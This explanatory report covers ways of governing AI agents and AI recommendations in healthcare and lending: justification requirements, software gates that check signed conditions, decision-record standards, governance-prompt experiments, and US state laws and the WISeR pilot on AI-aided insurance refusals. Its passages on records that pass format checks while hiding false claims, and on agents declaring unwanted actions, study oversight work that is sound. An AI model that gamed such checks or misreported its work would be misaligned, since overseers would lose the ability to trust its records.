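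The second model can add something to a good test record, because an argument can identify a fact that changes the odds. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time, and another is right 80% of the time but gives arguments. When they disagree, the doctor should usually follow the first. But say that the first system errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, and that a certain drug allergy is present in 8 of those 10 and in only 2 of the other 990. The system is then right for only 2 of the 10 patients with the allergy, so a doctor whose attention is drawn to the allergy has good reason to overrule the first system.

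A bad argument can also alert doctors to a bad recommendation. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, discuss the network that rated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low-risk. If a second model had to argue that these patients needed less aggressive treatment, doctors would probably recognise the argument as nonsense and ignore the recommendation. This assumes that doctors can tell good arguments from merely plausible ones, which needs to be tested in experiments. Using a model this way is also in some tension with the view of Babic and colleagues, who are sceptical of leaving moral reasoning to a machine at all.

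Some good recommendations would fail this test. Lithium was known to work before anyone could say why, and an AI system might find another treatment like that. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that rejecting every such recommendation would lead to worse decisions. They still give medical understanding some independent weight, because a doctor who understands an illness can adapt when something unexpected happens, while a system may not stay accurate when circumstances change.

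Patients could choose between the treatment the doctor can justify and the one the more reliable system recommends, but only in some cases. An unconscious patient cannot choose, and it makes no sense to ask two patients which of them should be treated first. Even a patient who can choose may find it hard to compare a doctor's reasons with a new system's test results.

### Fairness, challenges and trust

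Supporters of transparency often say that people need to see how a system works to detect unfairness, challenge decisions and trust the results. Defenders of justifiability claim that good reasons serve these purposes at least as well.

The hardest case for them is one of their own examples. Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The first model recommends refusal, and the second gives the reason that his score is below 720. That cut-off is reasonable, but so is 660, which is roughly where the system starts to reject similar white applicants. The banker sees one reasonable argument at a time and agrees with each, so she refuses Sam a loan that a white applicant with the same score would get.

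Defenders reply that explaining Sam's refusal would not expose the problem. Where past injustice has left racial groups with different levels of wealth, even an accurate forecast of repayment may depend partly on race or on something correlated with it. The unfairness in Sam's case comes from the two cut-offs, and the bank could detect this unfairness by regularly comparing the reasons it gives to different applicants.

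This would work if the second model's stated reason were always the credit score. But the stated reasons might instead be Sam's score, another black applicant's short job history and a third applicant's debts, which wouldn't conflict. The bank would then have to compare how often similar applicants of different races got loans, which it could do without either kind of account.

Defenders of this view argue that a person has grounds to contest a decision only if it fails to meet the proper standards. They say Dave has no such grounds, whatever part his ethnicity played, because palliative care is still best for him. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) take a more moderate position in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*. They think that contesting a decision requires transparency about both the system and the decision's rationale.

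The moderate position seems better. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassaemia, had something to challenge only because an explanation mentioned his diet. A good justification would probably have mentioned iron as well, but he could not have known in advance that he would be given a good one.

On this view, reasons help an expert judge whether to trust a recommendation, because any defence of a wrong decision must contain a mistake, which the expert may catch. A doctor who has checked the reasons can also take responsibility for acting on them. The argument is weakest when the reasons leave something out. If a recommendation for the bus driver mentioned only her pain, her doctor would find nothing wrong with it unless he asked about something it omitted.

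### When an institution owes a justification

Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for high-frequency trading, and for many other decisions they would require one only on request. But a person refused medical care or a government contract might have a right to one without having to ask. They think there is also a strong case for routinely justifying automated legal judgments and decisions with very severe consequences, such as those on a battlefield.

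Proponents of this view give several reasons for requiring justifications. One is to check power, since other people can challenge a decision-maker's reason once it is stated. Another is to make society stop and think. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and black patients turn out to be four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The hospital's reason holds if the white patients are sicker on the whole, but not if its tests are missing illness in black patients, because then it has not been treating the sickest first, even if it believed it was.

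Giving someone a justification can also show respect. If a hospital refuses to treat a patient, it may owe her an explanation that makes moral sense, even when the explanation will not change the decision.

### Several justifications for the same decision

Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can usually be justified in more than one way, just as judges can reach the same verdict for different legal reasons. This may look like a serious weakness, because if the reasons need not be those that led to the decision, an institution could decide first and then pick whichever justification sounds best.

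Having several candidate arguments is mostly an advantage when deciding one patient's treatment. The second model could offer Alice three arguments, and she could accept the recommendation if any of them was medically sound and fitted her values. The arguments might rest on incompatible principles. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a utilitarian and a Kantian may each reject the other's reasons for abolishing slavery, but this doesn't weaken the case for abolition.

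The objection has more force when people are competing for something. A hospital might treat the sickest flu patients first and later switch to the poorest. The group it treats might end up racially balanced, and the hospital could give a respectable reason for treating each half. Babic and colleagues think the process could still be objectionable. At the least, the hospital should disclose and explain the switch, and its reason for switching may itself need justification. Requiring institutions to announce their principle beforehand would make it harder for them to choose one to suit the result.

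### Justifications that only placate

A justification might also serve only to make people accept what has happened to them. Babic and colleagues raise this possibility and compare such a justification to an opiate for the masses. They answer that if this is the best defence of giving justifications in some setting, people should reconsider giving them there. They add that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads.

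This view is a reasonable account of what a justification should be, but it is little help to a patient who cannot tell whether the explanation she was given is misleading. Asking whether her reply could still change anything would help. Alice heard an argument, answered it and got a different treatment. If Tom receives an eloquent letter after the last kidney has gone to someone else, the letter may be true and even kind, but it is much closer to placating him than to justifying the decision.

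### Earlier versions and a proposal from Singapore

Some of these ideas go back to Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*. They wanted the public to know what goal an algorithm serves, how its designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well it performs. They argued that explaining a single decision takes for granted that it is proper to judge people by the inputs used, which may be what the public should debate.

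Loi and colleagues describe an impersonal kind of justification, meant for society as a whole. Drawing on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, they hold that if an institution consistently uses a model with a justifiable goal and justifiable performance, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. Muralidharan and colleagues ask for more, counting a treatment as justifiable only if it fits the particular patient's values.

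Babic and colleagues also cite a 2022 article by Henin and Le Métayer as one attempt to put justifications into practice. It discusses justifiability together with contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) similarly separate explanation from justification, and argue that an automated decision is acceptable only if the people who receive it can see it as justified.

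Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) propose bringing the idea into health regulation. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, they review nine Singaporean documents, four on regulating AI and medical software and five codes of professional conduct. They recommend that official guidance allow evaluators to assess an AI tool by its justifiability if the tool is not explainable. Doctors would have to be able to justify relying on the tool's outputs, and the resulting decisions would have to fit patients' values.

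Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe their recommendations, which are not government policy, as prompts for thinking about policy. They limit their argument to trust and the patient's experience, and acknowledge that explanations also help with audits, error analysis, challenges and legal accountability. They think explanations may matter more for higher-risk diagnostic tools. Their review left out guidance written specifically for generative AI, which most agents run on.

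They add that a tool cannot be justified to patients who had no say in setting the criteria. A hospital that followed this advice would ask patients like Dave and Alice what they wanted from treatment before its developers decided to maximise quality-adjusted life years.

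## The view that software should check stated conditions before an agent acts

Good reasons protect a patient only if somebody checks them before the agent acts. An agent can write prescriptions faster than doctors can read them, so a hospital may want software that checks every one. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that institutions have long controlled doctors, judges and financial officers in a similar way. When a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, other people and organisations must confirm certain facts, such as the validity of her licence, before the prescription goes through, but nobody supervises her thinking.

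### The case for written conditions

Software applies a written condition the same way at any hour, and it does so before any harm occurs. For example, a governance layer can stop a patient from receiving a second drug that is dangerous in combination with the first, whereas an audit might reveal the next month that she had received both.

If the hospital logs the facts and the version of the rules it used, anyone with access to the log can also rerun the check and will get the same result. They could not do this with a doctor's decision, or with a language model that may answer the same question differently the next time.

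Uniform rules would also have helped Sam, the loan applicant whose bank held him to a higher cut-off than it used for similar white applicants. If the bank had used software to apply one written cut-off to everyone, Sam would have got the same answer as a white applicant with the same score.

The check does not depend on the agent's skill or honesty. Many safeguards monitor which tools an agent calls and with what settings. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that a prescription can look normal in these respects even if the prescriber's licence is no longer valid, because the licence's status is recorded in an outside system that the safeguard does not check.

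### How a prescription gets through

In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the agent may plan however it likes but cannot issue a controlled drug itself. It has to go through five steps:

1. The agent declares that it wants to prescribe the drug. A central program, the hub, gives this request a random identification number and lists the statements that it requires.
2. The agent collects the statements from three independent services, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles. One holds the patient's record, one checks for drug interactions and one checks the prescriber's licence. Each service puts the request's number and an expiry time in its statement and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
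3. The hub verifies the signatures, confirms that every statement carries the right number and has not expired, and makes sure that none is missing.
4. The hub applies the hospital's policy to the facts in the statements. Unless the policy permits the action, the hub refuses it.
5. If the policy permits it, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent a permission that covers only this action. It then adds the decision to a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so that a later change to an old entry would show.

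The agent delivers the statements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the services' keys. It also cannot reuse last week's interaction check for a new drug, because the number would not match. For a condition that needs a calculation, such as a dose, the agent can run code that the hospital has approved and submit a proof that the code ran correctly.

In compact form, the example policy from the start of the report permits the prescription if

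no harmful interaction **and** valid licence **and** age ≥ 18 **and** (controlled drug → prescriber authorised for its class) **and** (transferred patient → records released),

where the arrow means "if … then". Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept, and uses the prescription to illustrate the model. The paper reports no trial with patients.

### True statements and the wrong drug

Suppose two 58-year-old patients see the same doctor about back pain. One has cancer that has spread to her spine, and weaker painkillers no longer help. The other strained his back in the garden yesterday and has taken nothing for it. Neither takes a medicine that interacts with oxycodone, and neither has transferred from another provider. The hub therefore receives the same facts about both. Its policy always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so it must permit oxycodone for both patients.

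Every statement about the gardener is true, but he doesn't need an opioid. He should have one only if his pain is bad enough, and the milder options poor enough, for the expected benefit of oxycodone to outweigh its risks. Doctors would say that the drug has to be indicated, but the policy doesn't include this condition.

A hospital could add "the drug is indicated" as a sixth condition, but it would then have to decide who or what can sign it. The licence service checks a register, and no register lists the people who need opioids. The record system could confirm that the chart contains a diagnosis of severe pain, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. Another program could compare the case with a clinical guideline, or a second doctor could examine the patient and sign her judgement. The hub would treat that signature like any other, although the doctor would have done most of the checking.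 Similarly, a brokerage could require a statement that the client will not need the money soon, but someone would have to ask him.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges three limits. A signature shows that a service made a statement, but the statement may still be false. A fact can change between the check and the action. The agent may also declare an action that the person it works for did not want, much as a doctor can follow every procedure while prescribing for an illegitimate purpose.

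A failed condition is usually stronger evidence about a recommendation's merit than a satisfied one. A dangerous interaction may be reason enough not to prescribe a drug, but the absence of one is hardly a reason to prescribe it. This kind of check can therefore catch some wrong recommendations, but it can't establish that a recommendation is right. Even describing interactions as "cleared" in the interaction statement involves some clinical judgement, because many interactions raise a risk without ruling the drug out, and somebody has decided how much extra risk is acceptable.

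### When the software should abstain

When a premise is missing, one option is to make no recommendation. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to antibiotics that doctors must choose before a laboratory has identified the bacterium. Clinical rules first pick out classes of antibiotic that might suit the patient. Separate governance rules then determine whether the system may recommend one. The system either recommends a class of antibiotic or abstains, and abstaining counts as correct when the rules call for it.

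The framework has five categories of abstention. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

| Category | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Required information is absent or incomplete | Nobody has recorded whether the patient is allergic to penicillin |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The rules cannot assess a risk factor | She was recently in a hospital abroad, and the rules do not cover the resistant bacteria found there |
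| Conflicting signals | The facts trigger rules that are incompatible | One entry in her chart reports a severe allergy and another reports none |
| Explicit exclusion | The case belongs to a group that the system must leave alone | She is pregnant, and the rules exclude pregnancy |
| Conservative ambiguity | Uncertainty remains although the other conditions permit a recommendation | Her symptoms fit two infections that need different drugs |

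The governance rules can also block an antibiotic that the clinical rules allow. They prioritise narrow-spectrum drugs, which act on fewer kinds of bacteria, and require an explicit justification for a broader one. They are closer to a check on merit than the oxycodone policy is, because preferring the narrowest suitable drug is a judgement about good treatment.

When the system abstains, the doctor learns what kind of problem stopped it, which is more useful than a bare refusal. If the oxycodone policy worked this way, it could abstain for the gardener because his chart does not mention any milder drug. But a patient with a dangerous infection may need an antibiotic within hours, and if the system abstains, her doctor has to choose without its help. Gárate and colleagues accept this trade-off, and would rather avoid inappropriate recommendations than make more recommendations.

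Gárate and colleagues propose to test such a system on a fixed set of synthetic cases, each of which isolates one mechanism and has an expected output. The main measure is the proportion of cases in which the system does what its designers expected. This is a sensible way to find programming errors, but it cannot reveal a bad rule, because designers who are wrong about which antibiotic to use will also be wrong about the expected output. They state that the test does not assess clinical effectiveness.

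### Checking a hospital discharge

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, apply written rules to the coordination of care. Their main example is moving a patient from a hospital to a skilled nursing facility. An agent gathers the documents and drafts a referral for each facility. Before anything leaves the hospital, the ClinGuard software puts the proposal through five gates, and stops at the first one that it fails:

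1. The agent must have permission to see the data and to take this kind of action.
2. Every factual claim must point to a source.
3. The proposal must follow the rules of the hospital and the insurer, and all prerequisites must be in place.
4. The plan must be complete and consistent.
5. A named person must be responsible for it, and must sign it if the risk calls for that.

The software then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, or vetoes it and refers it to a person. Some of the rules turn vague clinical terms into numbers that software can apply, but a person has to choose those numbers. For example, a hospital might define "hemodynamic instability", a dangerous problem with the circulation, as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes.

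Wu and colleagues say that ClinGuard does not try to give clinical advice, and high-risk orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Approval of a referral would show that the documents were complete, the insurer's conditions were met and the facility offered the right kind of care, but not that the patient was well enough to leave or would do better there than at home.

To test the gates, Wu and colleagues took 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on records from a hospital research database. They inserted five kinds of fault into each, such as an invented policy number or a task marked as complete when it was only partly done. A fault counted as intercepted if the right check responded to the faulty version but not to the original. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of the 500 in the hospital set.

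In the synthetic set, the check caught 99% to 100% of four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites. The low figure is partly an artefact, because every original lacked a required form, so the check often responded to both the original and the altered version. The gates added less than 1% to the time each transaction took, and most of that time was spent waiting for the language model.

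These results show that the gates usually stop what they were built to stop. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the gates' own requirements, and acknowledge that naturally occurring errors may differ. A more awkward limitation is that no transaction in the tests reached approval, partly because forms, insurance records and contact details were missing, so the tests cannot show how reliably ClinGuard would let a good referral through. Wu and colleagues have proposed a randomised trial comparing ClinGuard with usual care in Duke Health's hospital units.

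### Records that set out the argument

A list of signed facts leaves out the argument that leads from the facts to the treatment. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record that includes this argument, with separate fields for the claim, the evidence, the warrants and the defeaters. A warrant is the step, often unstated, that connects the evidence to the claim. For the gardener, the claim would be that he should have oxycodone, and the evidence would be his back pain. The warrant would have to be something like "people with new back pain should have opioids before anything else". Once somebody has written this down, a doctor can see that it is wrong.

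The record also marks whether the person making the argument stated each part or the evaluator had to fill it in. Otherwise, a helpful evaluator could make a poor argument look better than it was.

Chang and Chang demonstrate the method on an argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better at maths. They split it into three claims. The first, that these pupils score higher, is acceptable if the data support it. The second, that lessons would raise scores, needs better evidence, because richer families may both pay for lessons and help with maths. The third, that schools should therefore fund lessons, fails as stated because it depends on the second. The same mistake can occur in a recommendation for an opioid that moves from "patients who took this drug recovered sooner" to "this drug will help her" and then to "she should have it".

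Under TRACE, a system must never make a lasting change without a record or treat an incomplete record as an acceptance. A favourable verdict concerns only how well the argument supports the claim and does not authorise the action, so a hospital can demand more when the stakes are high. Chang and Chang say the scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of reasoning in any objective sense. Their paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, and leaves the experiments for later.

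Brandes starts from what a reader needs to do with a record, which is to explain the decision, know its limits, work it out again and challenge it. He derives ten questions that the record must answer:

1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long?
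7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can a reader work out the decision again, and which parts cannot be repeated?
10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

The questions about authority and rule are especially useful when an AI system has contributed. Brandes would record the system's output as evidence and state separately who or what adopted it and under which rule. "The AI recommended oxycodone" would not be an acceptable answer to question 4. Question 7 would require the hospital to write that its approval covers the licence and the interactions but not the need for the drug. This would make it harder for a busy pharmacist to assume that approval means the drug is appropriate.

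### What a complete record leaves open

Software can confirm that a record has the right fields, but this proves little. Brandes built a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty, and it passed the basic format check he had designed earlier. Stricter checks rejected it, but people can get round those too. Brandes examined 25 public statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, and one platform had filled a required field with the French word for "empty". Eighteen of the 25 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule.

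He also constructed two records that passed every check. In the first, reviewers had disagreed about how to label an item in a dataset, but the record listed them as unanimous. A reader could discover this only by comparing the record with a log that someone else had kept.

The second record was true, but the decision was wrong. The rule covered changes that researchers made to a clinical trial after patients had started to enrol. The system applied it to a change made before enrolment began, even though the record included the dates. A careful reader could find this mistake by applying the rule to the evidence again, which is a good argument for keeping such records, but a general-purpose check could not, because it does not interpret the rule.

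A TRACE record for the bus driver could have the same weaknesses. It might list her pain, the drugs that had failed and a reasonable warrant, but nothing under defeaters. That could mean that she had no history of trouble with opioids, or that nobody had asked her. Someone could note in the record that she was asked, but as with the reviewers' false unanimity, only another source could confirm it. Even if everything in the record is true and the software has applied the rule correctly, the rule itself may be bad for patients.

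### Whether governance instructions improve the work

Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested whether a governance procedure makes agents better at healthcare administration. They added about 5,200 characters of instructions to the agent's prompt, including a working procedure and a list of matters it must not decide alone. No software enforced these instructions, so the study does not show what happens when an external gate can block the agent's actions.

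The agents worked on CHI-Bench, a set of 75 tasks in a simulated health system with 20 applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. In a third of the tasks, the agent acted for a doctor or hospital and asked an insurer to approve treatment. In another third, it acted for the insurer in such decisions, and in the rest it arranged patients' continuing care. An agent passed a task only if it met every required check.

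Johnson and Naimi also tried a different kind of instruction, which specified what the finished work should contain in each case. They based each specification on the policy for that case and on published standards, without looking at the answers. The table gives the percentage of the 25 tasks of each kind that Claude Opus 4.8 passed at the first attempt.

| Type of task | No added instructions | General procedure | Specification for the case |
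|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking approval | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| Insurer's decision | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Continuing care | 40% | 56% | 40% |

One task is worth four percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results for continuing care are also hard to compare because they come from different versions of the simulated patient, and the first figure is from the benchmark's public results. When Johnson and Naimi gave the general procedure to another leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it passed 2 of 24 continuing-care tasks, compared with 6 without it.

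The procedure made little difference to some models and harmed others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on tasks that involved seeking approval rose from 12% to 32%, but its average score on the insurer's tasks fell by about a quarter of the full range. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6, passed 2 of 20 tasks with no added instructions, 1 with the full procedure, and 4 with only a sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure uses up limited capacity that the model needs for the task. This is plausible, but the differences for Qwen3.6 are too small to be statistically reliable.

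The 68% is weaker evidence for specific rules than it looks, because Johnson and Naimi had refined the specifications by studying failures on the same 25 tasks. They later froze the instructions and reran the tasks. The agent passed 17 tasks with the facts about each case included and 12 without them. The difference may be real, but new tasks would test it better.

The improvement also came largely from better paperwork. The most important correction made the agent use the billing and diagnosis codes in the patient's chart instead of those a textbook would recommend. This helps patients whose insurers would otherwise reject their claims, but it is not evidence that the agent got better at judging whether they needed the treatment.

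When the procedure failed to help, the cause was usually poor judgement. In the failures on the insurer's tasks, the agent had read the relevant evidence but still reached the wrong decision. Johnson and Naimi tried eight further measures on these tasks, including longer reasoning, worked examples and a debate between several agents, but none turned a failure into a pass.

In some tasks that involved seeking approval, a tool recommended submitting the request although something in the case ruled it out. One model always overruled the tool, while another always followed it. Telling the second model that it could overrule the tool changed nothing. Johnson and Naimi then noticed that they had urged the agent, in their own procedure, to bring every case to a conclusion. They rewrote that paragraph so that denying a request, not submitting it, gathering more information and referring it to a person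 all counted as complete results. The task that had been hardest to fix went from zero to full marks. This is limited evidence, but it fits Gárate and colleagues' decision to treat abstention as a correct output.

### Who decides what the rules say

The main objection to this view is that it leaves the question of merit to whoever wrote the rules. The policy permits oxycodone for the gardener because its writers left out a condition about milder drugs, perhaps without noticing, so passing the check does not show that he needs it. Someone must still decide which actions are risky enough to check. Software also applies bad rules consistently, including one that uses past medical spending to decide who gets extra care.

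Supporters can reply that handing the question over is an advantage. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and patients can consult the research and discuss a rule for weeks before it affects anyone. Wu and colleagues give each rule a version number, an accountable owner, named approvers and tests it must pass. Before a change takes effect, staff apply it to stored transactions to see which ones it would newly allow or block. Wu and colleagues also want hospitals to publish their rules so others can inspect, contest and reuse them.

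This could improve the rules themselves. Suppose a committee wants to require a trial of milder painkillers before any opioid. It finds that the rule would have blocked 300 of last year's prescriptions, reads the charts and discovers that 40 were for patients with severe cancer pain. It can then write an exception before the rule leaves anyone without pain relief. A doctor deciding one case at a time would find it much harder to notice this pattern.

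The reply works best for rules that almost every competent doctor would accept, such as not giving penicillin to someone with a severe allergy to it. For these rules, passing the check is nearly the same as acting rightly. The reply is less convincing when good doctors disagree, because a committee can settle what the hospital will do by approving a rule, but its approval doesn't establish which doctors are right.

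Rules also need continuing work. Wu and colleagues warn that rules can drift from current practice unless someone reviews and retires them. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulated hospitals that adopted a set of controls for their agents. In the simulation, about 80% of the benefit disappeared if adoption stalled, although this figure depends on probabilities they assumed.

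No committee will foresee every patient's circumstances, either. ClinGuard refers unexpected events, such as a patient leaving hospital against medical advice, to a person. If the rules cover too little, staff may get so many referrals that they stop reading them carefully. But if the committee adds a condition for every possibility, someone has to collect and confirm all those facts for each patient. A rule could have required a doctor to ask the bus driver about her job and past opioid use, which would have filled the gaps in her records, but it could not determine how much pain she should tolerate to stay alert while driving.

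## The view that a qualified person must make the judgement

Supporters of professional judgement think a doctor should decide with the bus driver how much pain she should put up with to stay alert at work, whatever a governance layer has already confirmed. Many also want a clinician to make any decision to refuse insurance payment for treatment, and several US states have recently written this into law.

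### What a professional adds

A doctor can find out things that no form covers. If the driver hesitates when he mentions opioids, he can ask why and learn about the clinic she attended fifteen years ago. He can also do more than allow or block the prescription. He might suggest a drug that doesn't cause drowsiness, or a small dose that she takes only on her days off.

The doctor must also answer for what he does. The driver can ask for his reasons, a court can order him to pay damages, and a licensing board can stop him practising. An AI agent has no licence for a board to take away. A company can pay for the harm its agent causes, but if nobody there looked at this patient's case, nobody there can explain why the drug seemed right for her. The threat of a penalty gives the doctor a reason to look carefully before he signs, but only if someone is likely to notice when he doesn't.

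On this view, a qualified person who signs off on an AI recommendation must also judge whether it is justified. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares a bank that uses an outside credit score to a judge who consults an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they are free to do so, and a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. By the same reasoning, a doctor who adopts an AI recommendation needs their own reasons for thinking it right.

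A qualified person has the authority to give advice but can still be wrong. Susan, the doctor who was inclined to recommend chemotherapy to Dave, was experienced and conscientious, but the AI system was right about him and she was wrong. Anyone who holds that a qualified person must make the judgement therefore needs a standard for deciding whether that person has judged well, and health insurers already use one.

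### Medical necessity

Insurers use the standard of medical necessity to decide whether care is clinically warranted and therefore covered. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes how Medicare applies this standard. National and local coverage rules set evidence-based requirements for particular treatments. Contractors can check a patient's records against these requirements before paying, but do so for only a small percentage of claims. For some treatments, the doctor must request approval beforehand, which is called prior authorisation.

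Suppose a coverage rule allows a steroid injection into the spine only if the pain has lasted four weeks and exercise and ordinary painkillers have not helped. A reviewer would refuse the injection for the gardener who strained his back yesterday. He met the oxycodone policy's conditions because they concerned matters like the doctor's licence, whereas this rule concerns whether he needs the treatment. The reviewer can check the four weeks from the dates in a patient's chart, but she needs clinical judgement to decide whether the patient gave the exercises a fair try.

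This does test merit, but only to a limited extent. The reviewer usually sees only the records, so she may refuse a treatment the patient needs if his doctor forgot to write something down. If she approves it, the insurer will pay, but the patient may still have a better option or not want the treatment. Oxycodone could be medically necessary for the bus driver and still be wrong for her, since the standard doesn't include how she feels about driving while drowsy.

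### New state laws

National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four state laws that limit how insurers use AI in these reviews. In the table, a "clinical peer" is roughly a clinician whose field is similar to that of the clinician who requested the treatment.

| State and start date | Who must take part in a refusal | Limits on relying on AI | What the insurer must disclose |
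|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 1 January 2027 | A qualified human reviewer, with a clinical peer | AI must not supersede the peer's judgement | Nothing specific to patients or doctors |
| Iowa, 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | AI must not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care | Written reasons, the criteria used and how to appeal; the reviewer's qualifications, to the requesting doctor only |
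| Utah, 1 January 2027 | A person who exercises independent medical judgement | The person must not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source | Its use of AI, to the state insurance department and on its website |
| Washington, 11 June 2026 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | The insurer must not rely solely on AI, and the reviewer must consider the individual patient | The reviewer's credentials, to patient and doctor; the percentage of refusals that AI aided, to the state |

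All four laws regulate who decides, but they do much less to define a good reason. Washington's law does the most, requiring reviewers to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and forbidding an insurer's AI system from using group data alone. Whether a particular treatment is necessary still depends on the coverage criteria. Iowa's law requires the insurer to state its reasons and criteria, which helps the patient to challenge them but does not ensure that they are good.

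Suppose an AI system drafts 60 refusals, and a doctor employed by the insurer glances at a summary of each and signs them all. In Georgia the insurer could point out that a clinical peer had taken part. In Utah a regulator would need to establish whether she had exercised independent judgement, which is hard to do from outside. A regulator in Washington could at least check whether she had opened the patients' histories. A rule that specifies what reviewers must look at is therefore easier to enforce than one that requires independent judgement.

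A ban on relying "solely" on AI is also easy to satisfy, because a reviewer can give the AI system's recommendation nearly all the weight and still have considered something else. The Court of Justice of the European Union was stricter about credit in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Górski explains that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the lender cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve the result.

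The states require human review of refusals, and Iowa also requires it for downgrades. This makes sense for insurance, where a patient usually has more to fear from a wrongful refusal than from a wrongful approval. But when an AI agent recommends the wrong treatment, the patient can be harmed because everyone approves it.

### The WISeR pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a federal experiment in which people review AI recommendations on a large scale. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is expected to run until the end of 2031. It applies prior authorisation to 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

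*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, sets out the procedure. A doctor sends the patient's records to a technology company hired by the agency, and the company usually has three days to respond. If it refuses, the doctor can try again as often as she likes and discuss the case with another clinician. She can also treat the patient without asking, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays it. The company may use AI, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

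CMS says WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. But GAO found that the new procedure could affect decisions on claims, and concluded that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

The payment scheme has attracted the most suspicion. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, whereas WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. CMS says it audits their decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate ones and pays nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. It can also remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

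The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for records of the pilot in January 2026 and sued in March. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) seeks the release of the records, not a halt to WISeR. In September EFF published about 1,000 pages obtained through the case. According to EFF, they show that poor quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%, which is a weak penalty if careless refusals also save a reviewer's time.

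The records also describe long delays, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited for procedures. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Such an approval did not show that the patient needed the treatment.

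In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a further release in October and called for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson (2026) described letters from that release in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had apparently sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix, which covers Washington, that some of its letters were blank or incomplete, and questioned its pattern of refusals.

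Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The letters show that some patients and doctors had no written reasons to respond to. Without reasons, an assurance that a clinician had reviewed the case was of little use to them. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

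Delay can also harm a patient whose treatment the company eventually approves. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma. For several years he had driven two and a half hours every three months for a spinal injection. When he made the trip in February, he learned that he needed approval first and had to go back about a month later. The two trips took ten hours. His clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, but he didn't go.

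### Whether the reviews are substantive

EFF found that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that draws on reporting by *The Washington Post*. But CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so even careful reviewers might refuse many requests. Some refusals may also reflect missing documents rather than a judgement that the patient did not need treatment.

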